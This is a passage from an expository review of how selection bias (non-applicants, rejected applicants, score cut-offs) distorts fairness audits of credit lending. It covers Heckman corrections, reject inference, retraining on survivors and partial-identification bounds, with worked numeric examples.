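The calculation needs a variable, such as distance from a branch, that affects whether people apply but not whether they repay. Without one, λ is only a curved function of the same details that predict repayment. The auditor must then rely on the exact shape of the bell curve to tell whether a detail goes with low default because it makes people safer or because it changes who applies. Assets are unsuitable because they also affect repayment. Even distance from a branch is doubtful if people in remote places have less secure jobs. A randomised mailing is a better choice because chance alone decides who gets a letter, but only about 0.5% to 9% of people responded in the trials described earlier.

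Low application rates make the estimate much less reliable. Suppose the default rates in the two towns are still 11% and 8%, but only 30% and 10% of people apply. Heckman's bell curve now gives a risk of about 17% for everyone, while a straight line through the same two points gives 21.5%. An auditor can't tell from the data which is closer, because no more than 30% of people applied in either town. This example is closer to what a real auditor would face, since 33% of adults in the Federal Reserve's survey applied for credit.

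Bloom, Preiss and Trussell (1983), in *Mortgage Lending Discrimination and the Decision to Apply*, pointed out that earlier studies of lenders' decisions had ignored the possibility that lenders discourage members of protected groups from submitting a written application, which could distort the results. They developed ways to test and correct for both this discouragement and self-selection, with or without data on non-applicants. An auditor without data on non-applicants can't directly estimate the equation for the decision to apply, so the correction depends more on assumptions. Bloom and colleagues wanted to measure discrimination in approvals, not a gap in default risk.

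*Self-Selection and Tests for Bias and Risk in Mortgage Lending* argues that single-equation models of rejection and default are too simple, but adding equations is not always the best remedy. *Mortgage lending, sample selection and default* applies a selection model to approvals, using mortgage applications from the 1990 Boston data and foreclosures on FHA-insured loans from 1992. A simple default model seemed to have substantial selection bias, but most of that bias arose because the foreclosure data lacked credit history and other details that the application data contained. A lender that records such details may therefore have much less bias to correct.

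Zhang (2010), in *Fair Lending Analysis of Mortgage Pricing*, reached a similar conclusion at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. Zhang used Heckman's model to check whether approval decisions had affected comparisons of mortgage prices at two banks. Both the test for selection bias and the correction were sensitive to omitted variables, so Zhang recommended studying each bank's lending policies first. This is sensible advice for auditors because the effect of a missing variable can look just like selection.

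*Deep Heckman for Loan Evaluation* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the method's simple equations with neural networks. It models approval and repayment jointly, along with the correlation between their unrecorded causes. On data from a peer-to-peer lending platform, the model predicted repayment more accurately than the alternatives tested. Neural networks can represent more complicated patterns than linear equations, but they can't supply a variable that affects selection without affecting repayment. The model also corrects only for approval selection, so it would not help with people who never applied.

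No published study appears to model the decision to apply as dependent on people's financial assets and then compare the gap in default risk between groups before and after the correction. The mortgage studies above come closest. They suggest that a correction can matter, but they don't show how much an audit's measured gap would change if people like Dana were included.

### Filling in the outcomes of rejected applicants

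Lenders have put more effort into reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid and corrects only for approval selection. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, attribute the need for it to a variable that influenced approval but is missing from the new model's data. If no such variable is missing, a good model of accepted applicants also works for rejected applicants with similar files. But if a loan officer rejected someone because of a court judgment that isn't in the data, that person is probably riskier than an accepted applicant with the same file.

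The common methods differ mainly in how they fill the gap:

- Extrapolation fits a model to borrowers and uses its predictions for rejected applicants.
- A hard cut-off labels each rejected applicant a defaulter or a repayer, depending on whether their predicted risk is above or below a chosen level.
- Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into score bands and assumes that they default more often than accepted applicants in the same band, by an amount the analyst chooses.
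- Self-learning labels the rejected applicants whose outcomes seem clearest, adds them to the data, refits the model and repeats.

*Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some researchers attribute any benefit to chance, while others find moderate gains. The assumption made about rejected applicants can greatly affect a fairness audit. Suppose a bank rejects 20% of group A's applicants and 40% of group B's, and the people it approves default at 5% in both groups. A model fitted to borrowers predicts that rejected applicants in both groups would default at 15%. The default rate for all applicants would then be 7% in group A and 9% in group B, a gap of 2 points. If the analyst instead assumes that rejected applicants are twice as risky as the model predicts, the rates become 10% and 15%, a gap of 5 points. The bank has no repayment data on rejected applicants to help it choose between these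 estimates.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, give a general formula for this error. In terms of default risk, it is

imputed gap = true gap + (rB × eB − rA × eA),

where r is the share of a group that the bank rejects, and e is the predicted default rate of its rejected applicants minus their true rate. If rejected applicants in the example would really default at 30%, the prediction is 15 points too low in both groups. The error in the gap is 0.4 × (−15) − 0.2 × (−15) = −3 points. So an auditor can be equally wrong about the rejected applicants in two groups and still mismeasure the gap, because the bank rejects more people from one of them.

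The same mistake that makes the audit understate the gap in default risk can make it overstate the gap in approval rates among applicants who would repay. In the example, the bank approves 84% of these applicants in group A and 67% in group B, a gap of 17 points. Using the imputed outcomes, the auditor would calculate rates of 82% and 63%, a gap of 19 points.

Leaving out rejected applicants is worse for this second measure. Everyone with a repayment record was approved, so the approval rate among good borrowers is 100% in both groups and the gap is always zero. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that trains a model to shrink the imputed gap may exploit the prediction errors without shrinking the true gap.

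The proposed remedy is an algorithm that limits the imputed gap and the estimated error in it each to half of the gap the lender will tolerate. It estimates the error for rejected applicants by reweighting people the lender accepted in the past, and it also encourages the lender to approve a wider range of people. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well on fairness and performance as an algorithm given every applicant's true outcome. But it assumes that approvals depend only on recorded details, which is doubtful for a bank whose staff can overrule the score.

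### How well reject inference performs in tests

In their partly simulated test on Australian loan applications, Coston and colleagues compared models fitted only to funded applicants with models that used extrapolation. One version of extrapolation filled in predicted risks for unfunded applicants. Another also replaced funded applicants' outcomes with predicted risks, which smooths out chance variation.

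Both versions ranked applicants more accurately than the models fitted only to funded applicants. When Coston and colleagues searched for the least unequal model among those of similar accuracy, extrapolation led to smaller disparities between regions than a reweighting method. Evaluating the models on funded applicants alone understated the disparities for every method and overstated the accuracy of several.

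The simulation is good evidence that evaluating a model on funded applicants can mislead, but weaker evidence that extrapolation would fix the problem at a real bank. Extrapolation requires that funding depend only on recorded details and chance, and that every kind of applicant have some chance of a loan. The simulation met the first condition by design, but a real bank's lending may not.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a much rarer kind of data, a set of 1,967 loans that Monedo, which made very small loans in Spain, had approved at random. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so these figures imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted.

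Kozodoi and colleagues fitted models to about 39,600 accepted and 18,000 rejected applications, handling the rejected ones in different ways, and tested the models on the randomly approved loans. The last column of the table gives the average default rate if the lender accepted only the 20% to 40% of applicants that the model ranked safest.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate of those accepted |
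|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman's model in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the established methods made almost no difference, and two made the results much worse. Labelling every rejected applicant a defaulter gave the worst model, even though most of them probably would have defaulted. The most successful method first discarded rejected applicants who were either very unlike the accepted ones or almost identical to them. It then labelled a selection of the rest with a simple model and trained a more powerful model on the enlarged data. Most of the gain came from filtering out unsuitable applicants. The improvement is worth having,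 but the evidence for it comes from the researchers who designed the method and from a single lender with an extremely high default rate.

In a separate simulation, Heckman's model did best when staff overruled the score in more than 20% of cases for reasons hidden from the model. It did badly when approvals followed the score closely. A lender that approves loans automatically may therefore gain little from the method, while a bank whose officers use a lot of discretion could gain more.

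The results on evaluation matter more for audits. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from accepted applicants alone, they were typically off by 0.12, a large error for this measure. Reweighting didn't help, as the error was 0.13. Their own method reduced it to 0.01. The method takes each rejected applicant's default risk from an earlier credit score, uses that probability to randomly assign default or repayment, and calculates the AUC for accepted and rejected applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

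An auditor could calculate a gap between groups in the same way. Kozodoi and colleagues tested accuracy and profit but did not compare groups. Valdrighi and colleagues' formula implies that a method could estimate overall accuracy well and still get the gap wrong if the earlier score was less accurate for one group or the bank had rejected more of that group's applicants.

### When the data do not identify the correction

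Bücker's study of the German bank raises a more basic objection, that lending data may not determine the correction at all. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if a large enough sample would determine its value. When approvals depend on hidden information about repayment, ordinary loan records don't identify the default risk of rejected applicants. The same records could come from a bank that rejected fairly risky applicants or one that rejected extremely risky ones.

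A statistician can correct for this with a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but has no influence of its own on approval. (Heckman's method needs the reverse, a variable that affects approval but not repayment.) Suppose people who have lived longer at their current address repay more often, but the bank ignores length of residence. If the bank still approves them more often than other applicants with similar files, it must have recognised good borrowers in some other way. The strength of that pattern shows how much hidden information the bank had.

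Bücker co-wrote a 2013 study of the German data that used this variable, the number of months at the current address. It was a natural choice because, of the 13 characteristics in the bank's scorecard, it had the least detectable effect on approval. Bücker has now reproduced the study's results almost exactly and tested the other requirement, that the variable predicts default. It barely does, with a test statistic of 0.33, far below the 10 that Bücker uses as a standard.

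The published estimate implies that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for someone with the same recorded characteristics who would default. Bücker's 95% range runs from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and Bücker doesn't guarantee that the range has 95% coverage. The bank's ability to spot good borrowers beyond what was in the file could therefore have been anywhere from slight to nearly perfect. These possibilities imply very different default rates among rejected applicants, but the statistical software reports a single best estimate.

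None of the other 12 characteristics would have worked, because only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, and it was also one of the strongest influences on approval. Bücker found the same problem in more than 1.8 million applications from 2014 to the US online lender Lending Club. All six available characteristics affected approval, and the credit score explained about five times as much of the approval decision as of default.

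Bücker proves that if a lender builds the best possible score for predicting default, a characteristic that predicts default can't also be irrelevant to approval, because the score will include anything that helps. The proof assumes that approvals depend only on the score, apart from chance, and that the lender and the statistician care about the same outcome in the same population. The exception is a characteristic that predicts default in a way the score can't represent. For example, if people with very low and very high values both default more, a score that allows only a straight-line effect could miss the pattern. In Bücker's simulations, a characteristic that the score used only partly was no more useful than one it used fully, so the exception applies only if the score misses the pattern entirely.

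Heckman's method has a similar problem with approvals, since a lender interested in default has little reason to consider a variable unrelated to it. Outside events can sometimes help. Blattner and Nelson, for example, used regulatory examinations that led banks to lend more freely for a time. The proof also doesn't cover self-selection, because people don't decide whether to apply by calculating the best prediction of their own default. A suitable variable for that decision could exist, but the auditor would need data on it for non-applicants too.

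### Retraining on survivors

Lenders update their models regularly, so an error in handling rejected applicants can carry over into later models. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) simulated a bank that starts with a random set of customers, then in each later round adds only the new people its current model accepts and retrains. On three loan datasets, accuracy fell slightly while precision (the share of approved people who repay) and recall (the share of good borrowers who get approved) appeared to improve. Someone watching precision and recall would think the model was getting better, even though it was losing information about the people it refused.

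Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) examined what happens when such a bank also uses reject inference. According to Bücker, they found that these methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses. The direction differs from the earlier simulation, but in both cases a standard measure improves as the bank's data become less representative. Accuracy can hide poor recall when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay, a model that approves all 800 and 150 of the 200 defaulters is 85% accurate. A model that approves 700 of the good borrowers and none of the defaulters is 90% accurate, but it refuses 100 people who would have repaid.

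*Balancing Performance and Inclusion* reports a related trade-off for a new form of self-learning. The method kept a competitive AUC and beat established methods on a measure designed for reject inference, but improving one score tended to worsen the other. A lender that chooses its method by AUC alone could therefore pick one that handles rejected applicants badly.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) propose that lenders approve a small share of the applicants they would normally reject and observe what happens. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. A lender considering only accuracy would have approved none of them. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) describes this as a diagnostic that needs no assumptions. That is an advantage over the other methods in this section, as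 long as the lender chooses the applicants at random.

Measuring a gap between groups takes many more loans than detecting a problem. A lender that rejects 20,000 people a year could fund 1,000 of them at the 5% rate, 500 from each group. If about 20% of these borrowers defaulted, the estimated gap in default rates among rejected applicants would still have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

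## Corrections that give a range

Trial loans to rejected applicants can show how those applicants would repay, but not how people who never applied would. If the data contain nobody like the people who never applied, any single figure for their risk depends on an assumption. An auditor can instead calculate bounds, the lowest and highest gap in default risk between groups that the data and any stated assumptions allow. Much of the work on such bounds builds on a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski.

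### A gap with half of one group missing

In the original example, 80% of group A and 50% of group B have assets. Suppose now that everyone with assets applies and nobody else does. The bank funds all the applicants, and 5% default in each group, so an audit of applicants finds no gap. The data contain nothing about the other 20% of group A and 50% of group B, whose default risk could be anything from 0% to 100%.

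Group A's overall risk is 0.8 × 5% = 4% if none of its missing members would default, and 24% if all of them would. Group B's is between 0.5 × 5% = 2.5% and 52.5%. The gap, Group B's risk minus Group A's, could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 − 24 = −21.5 points to 52.5 − 4 = 48.5 points. The width of this range, 70 points, is the sum of the two missing shares, so a larger sample with the same missing shares would not narrow it.

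To narrow it, the auditor has to say something about the missing people. Suppose credit records suggest that their risk is between 5% and 30%. Group A's risk is then 5% to 10% and group B's is 5% to 17.5%, so the gap is between −5 and 12.5 points. If the auditor also assumes that the missing people have the same risk *m* in both groups, the gap is

(2.5 + 0.5 × *m*) − (4 + 0.2 × *m*) = 0.3 × *m* − 1.5,

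which runs from 0 points when *m* is 5% to 7.5 points when *m* is 30%. The true gap in the example is 4.5 points, because people without assets default 20% of the time. The applicants-only figure of zero is right only if *m* is 5%, meaning that the people who stayed away are exactly as safe as those who applied.

Real audits miss more people than this. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 33% of adults applied. If that share held in both groups, the range for all adults would be 134 points wide without further assumptions, out of a possible 200. Among people who want credit, roughly one in six is a discouraged borrower. If that share held in both groups and the bank funded every applicant, the range would be about 33 points wide. An auditor can therefore narrow the range by choosing a smaller reference population, but is then answering a different question.

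Bounds also show how much a single estimate depends on its assumptions. In the earlier example of two towns with identical residents, 90% of people apply in the town with a bank branch, and 11% of those applicants default. The risk of everyone in that town is at least 0.9 × 11% = 9.9% and at most 19.9%. Heckman's model gave 12%, so its error is at most 7.9 percentage points. If only 30% of people apply, the bounds are 3.3% and 73.3%. Heckman's bell curve gave 17% in that case and a straight line gave 21.5%, and the data are compatible with both.

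The same reasoning applies to comparisons of models. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a test of whether an algorithm already in use could have achieved the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal approval rates when some outcomes are missing. The analyst must fill in those outcomes the same way for the algorithm and the alternatives. A single answer is possible if people with the same recorded details have the same risk whether or not their outcomes are in the data.

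### Consistent Range Approximation

An auditor who doesn't know how people missing from the data would behave may know why they are missing. Zhu, Sabri and colleagues (2022) use such knowledge in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* to bound a model's fairness measure, such as its gap in approval rates, in a population that the data misrepresent, though their method doesn't bound default risk.

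The correction starts with a causal diagram that has an arrow into the selection node from everything that affects whether a person enters the data. Suppose these factors are group, assets and having a secure job. If the diagram is right, applicants who share all three are typical of everyone who shares them, so the model's approval rate for those applicants also holds for similar people who did not apply. The number of people of each kind in the population is still unknown, and outside statistics help estimate it.

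Suppose that in both groups the model approves 95% of people with assets and a secure job, 85% of those with assets only, 40% of those with a secure job only and 20% of those with neither. The largest possible approval gap between groups A and B depends on the information available from a household survey.

| Outside statistics | Group A, at most | Group B, at least | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
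| None | 95% | 20% | up to 75 points |
| Share of each group with assets | 84% | 52.5% | up to 31.5 points |
| Shares with each combination of assets and job | 78% | 60% | exactly 18 points |

In the first row, the worst case is that everyone in group A has both advantages and everyone in group B has neither. In the second, the auditor knows that 80% of group A and 50% of group B have assets, but still has to assume the worst case for jobs. In the last row, the auditor assumes that half of the people in every category have a secure job.

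Zhu and colleagues define the range using "possible repairs", all the complete datasets that contain the biased data and agree with the diagram and the outside statistics. The true answer must lie between the lowest and highest values across these datasets. There may be infinitely many repairs, so the method uses formulas like the ones behind the table instead of listing them.

The last step is to train a model with a small upper bound on its gap. Ordinary training minimises prediction errors, and Zhu and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the upper bound once it exceeds a chosen limit. A finished model with an upper bound of 2 points is certified to have a gap of at most 2 points in the target population, provided the diagram is right and the samples are large.

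To certify zero disparity without outside statistics, the bank in the example would have to approve all four kinds of people at the same rate, ignoring assets and jobs. If it knows how common each kind is, it only has to make the two groups' average approval rates match.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on census incomes, law students' exam results, 3.2 million mortgage applications and synthetic data. They removed people from the training data by various rules and left the test data complete. Without outside data, models trained to have no gap in error rates kept it below 5 points on every real dataset. This training lowered the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by about 8% on the income data and less than 1% on the others. Most of the standard fairness methods they compared left larger gaps. In a test of equal rates of favourable predictions on the income data,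 adding partial outside statistics raised the F1 score from 0.52 to 0.59. The gap was zero with or without them. The bounds tightened as the method used statistics for more of the variables that affected selection.

In a case study of two Louisiana parishes, the method produced a fair model even though the outside data were real census figures that didn't exactly match the mortgage data. But Zhu and colleagues simulated the selection in this case study too, so they knew the right diagram, which an auditor of a real applicant pool would not know. Their mortgage model also predicts whether a lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid, so equal rates of predicted approval provide little information about default.

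They also examined when selection by itself makes a model unfair. Starting from synthetic data on which a good model would be fair, they tried five ways of selecting people. The gap in error rates stayed below 2 points in four cases but reached 23.5 points in the fifth, where selection depended on both the outcome and a characteristic related to group membership. Unrecorded wealth can create this kind of selection in lending.

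### How few missing people can make a measure uninformative

Fawkes and colleagues propose a causal sensitivity analysis, which measures how wrong a fairness figure could be as selection gets stronger. They express the strength of selection as the share of the reference population missing from the data. The auditor needs only a causal diagram and each person's group, outcome and model prediction.

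Many causal models fit the same data. But because each variable has only a few possible values, people fall into a limited number of types according to how they would respond to their circumstances. For example, one type would repay and appear in the data whatever their group. A causal model is then a list of how common each type is. A solver searches for the list that makes the unfairness as large as possible while matching the observed data and keeping the missing share within the chosen limit, then for the list that makes it as small as possible under the same constraints. The resulting bounds are valid even if the solver stops before finding the exact extremes, though they may be wider than necessary.

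Missing data can make some measures much more uncertain than others. Suppose a group has 1,000 people, of whom 950 are in the data. The model approves 95 of them, and 5 of those default. The approval rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 9.5%, if the model would approve none of the 50 missing people, to 14.5%, if it would approve them all, a range of 5 percentage points. But the default rate among approved people, which is 5.3% in the data, could be anywhere from 3.4% (5 of 145) to 38% (55 of 145). This range is wider because the missing people, though only 5% of the group, could be about a third of everyone approved.

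Fawkes and colleagues found that, on average across 14 benchmark datasets, equal approval rates were the most robust criterion and predictive parity the most fragile, though the order varied between datasets. Predictive parity compares how often the outcome being predicted, such as default, occurs among people with the same prediction. In a separate test on the income data, they allowed up to 5% of people to be missing and up to 5% of recorded outcomes to be wrong. The upper bound on the gap in error rates then reached its maximum possible value, so the data could no longer rule out the most extreme unfairness.

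This is a worst case, and the missing people are unlikely to be distributed in the most damaging way. Still, 5% is a small share to miss in lending, where an audit of applicants may leave out two-thirds of all adults.

### A credit-score cut-off with no loans below it

A rejected applicant's risk can be estimated from borrowers with similar files only if such borrowers exist, and *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows how often they don't. The November 2026 study covers 390,644 applications made in 2012 to the US online lender LendingClub. The company funded 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those loans (16.2%) ended in default. It funded none of the 180,903 applications with credit scores below its minimum of 660, and none of the 23,097 with no recorded score.

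Overlap therefore fails for 204,000 applications, just over half of the total, and reweighting can't help. A regression model will still produce a prediction for someone with a score of 580, but only by extending a pattern from people with scores of 660 or more.

Without assumptions, the default risk of all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%. If an auditor assumes that rejected applicants with scores of at least 660 would have defaulted at the same rate as borrowers, 16.2%, the range narrows to about 8% to 60%. It remains wide because the other rejected applicants have no comparable borrowers. If the auditor also assumes that these applicants are on average at least as risky as borrowers, the range is 16% to 60%.

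Mansouri uses a more flexible limit, which restricts how far the odds of default can differ between funded and unfunded people with the same file. If the limit is a factor of 2 and 10% of funded people with a given file default, then between about 5% and 18% of unfunded people with that file would default. Below the cut-off there is no observed default rate, so Mansouri has to apply the limit to an extrapolated prediction.

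Mansouri compared three models by the average size of their worst 5% of prediction errors. The model with the lowest average on funded loans (0.66) had the highest estimated average for all applicants (0.81). The estimates for all applicants depend heavily on the extrapolation, so they are better evidence that the ranking is uncertain than that it is reversed.

The study doesn't compare protected groups, but a cut-off can easily leave a larger share of one group than another without comparable borrowers. In Bakker and colleagues' data, which use a different scoring system, a cut-off of 660 would exclude more than half of the Black people and fewer than half of the White people.

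### Whether wide ranges are useful

A lender might reasonably object that a range of −21.5 to 48.5 points for the gap is too wide to be useful. Similarly, *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) describes the bounds from one earlier method as "often implausibly wide".

Reporting the middle of the range would not solve this. In the worked example, the midpoint with no assumptions is 13.5 points, three times the true gap. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, tested something similar for a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. They combined the bank's data with census data on occupation and ethnicity, and calculated the approval gap for many joint distributions that fit both. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true gap. The errors in the average of the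 possible values nearly cancelled out across all the cases, but in a single case the average was typically off by about 15 points.

A better response is to find out which information would narrow the range most. For the example in which only people with assets apply, the possibilities are:

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the missing people's risk | Gap in points | Width |
|---|---|---|
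| Nothing | −21.5 to 48.5 | 70 |
| At least 5% | −19 to 47.5 | 66.5 |
| At most 30% | −7.5 to 13.5 | 21 |
| Between 5% and 30% | −5 to 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Between 5% and 30%, and known to be 20% in group A | −3 to 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Between 5% and 30%, and known to be 20% in group B | 2.5 to 7.5 | 5 |
| Between 5% and 30%, and equal in both groups | 0 to 7.5 | 7.5 |

Knowing that missing people are riskier than applicants barely narrows the range, because the lower limit was already close to zero. A credible upper limit narrows it far more. After that, it is most useful to learn about the missing people in group B, because a larger share of that group is missing.

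Suppose a bank could lend to 400 randomly chosen people in group B who have no assets, and 80 of them defaulted. Allowing for sampling error, their risk would be about 16% to 24%, and the range for the gap, currently −5 to 12.5 points, would narrow to about 0.5 to 9.5 points. Making 400 such loans in group A instead would narrow it only to about −4 to 10 points. In practice, many people who don't apply would also turn down an offer, so the bank may have to settle for evidence from their other debts.

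More data on applicants would help much less. In one of Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 people cut the average width of the reported range from 0.61 to 0.15, but 0.09 of that width would remain however large the sample.

Which outcomes a lender recovers can also matter. Mansouri took LendingClub loans with known repayment, hid about 55% of the outcomes and then revealed some of them. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the uncertainty about a model's worst errors. Revealing the same number, chosen by how uncertain each outcome was and how much it could change the result, removed 61%. An auditor measuring a gap in average default risk between groups would probably gain less from this targeting, because every person in a group counts equally towards its average.

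Population statistics can also help, but usually only when combined with assumptions. In *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias*, Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023) give each person in the data an unknown weight. They then find the lowest and highest results possible with weights that match known population averages, such as those in a census. Like ordinary reweighting, this requires overlap. Even then, matching average incomes alone leaves default risk largely undetermined, because defaulters can be given larger weights than repayers with the same income, so the auditor also has to restrict how the weights vary.

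Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) tighten the bounds on average test scores in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* by assuming, for example, that scores are symmetric around their average. Default has only two possible values, so its distribution has no comparable shape to constrain.

Much of the narrowing therefore comes from assumptions, as critics say. But a single estimate also relies on assumptions, usually stronger ones. In the table, assuming equal risk in both groups narrows the range almost as much as learning group B's risk. That assumption requires no extra data, but it may be false. With a range, readers can see how much each assumption narrows it and reject the ones they don't believe. For this reason, Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

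A range can also be wide and still answer an audit's question. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, studied a credit score at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Among funded applicants, the score's mean squared error was 0.169 for people with below-median incomes and 0.136 for people with above-median incomes. When they allowed unfunded applicants to be riskier than funded ones with the same recorded details, the difference between income groups could disappear among all applicants only if the unfunded ones were at least 1.69 times as likely to default. They call this threshold the breakdown level.

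Someone at the bank may be able to judge whether 1.69 is plausible. At Monedo, the lender that approved some loans at random, rejected applicants were about twice as likely to default as accepted ones, but that comparison doesn't control for their recorded details. The result also depends on the measure used. The score's AUC was about the same for both income groups, but mean squared error tends to be higher in a group with more defaults, even when the score ranks its members equally well.

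The worked example also has a breakdown level. Group B is riskier than group A whenever the default risk of its missing members, the people without assets, is more than 3% plus 0.4 times the risk of group A's missing members. If group A's missing members would default 20% of the time, the threshold for group B's is 11%. An auditor who can't tell whether the gap between the groups is 2 points or 9 may still be confident that group B's missing members are more than about half as risky as group A's, which is enough to conclude that group B has the higher default risk.
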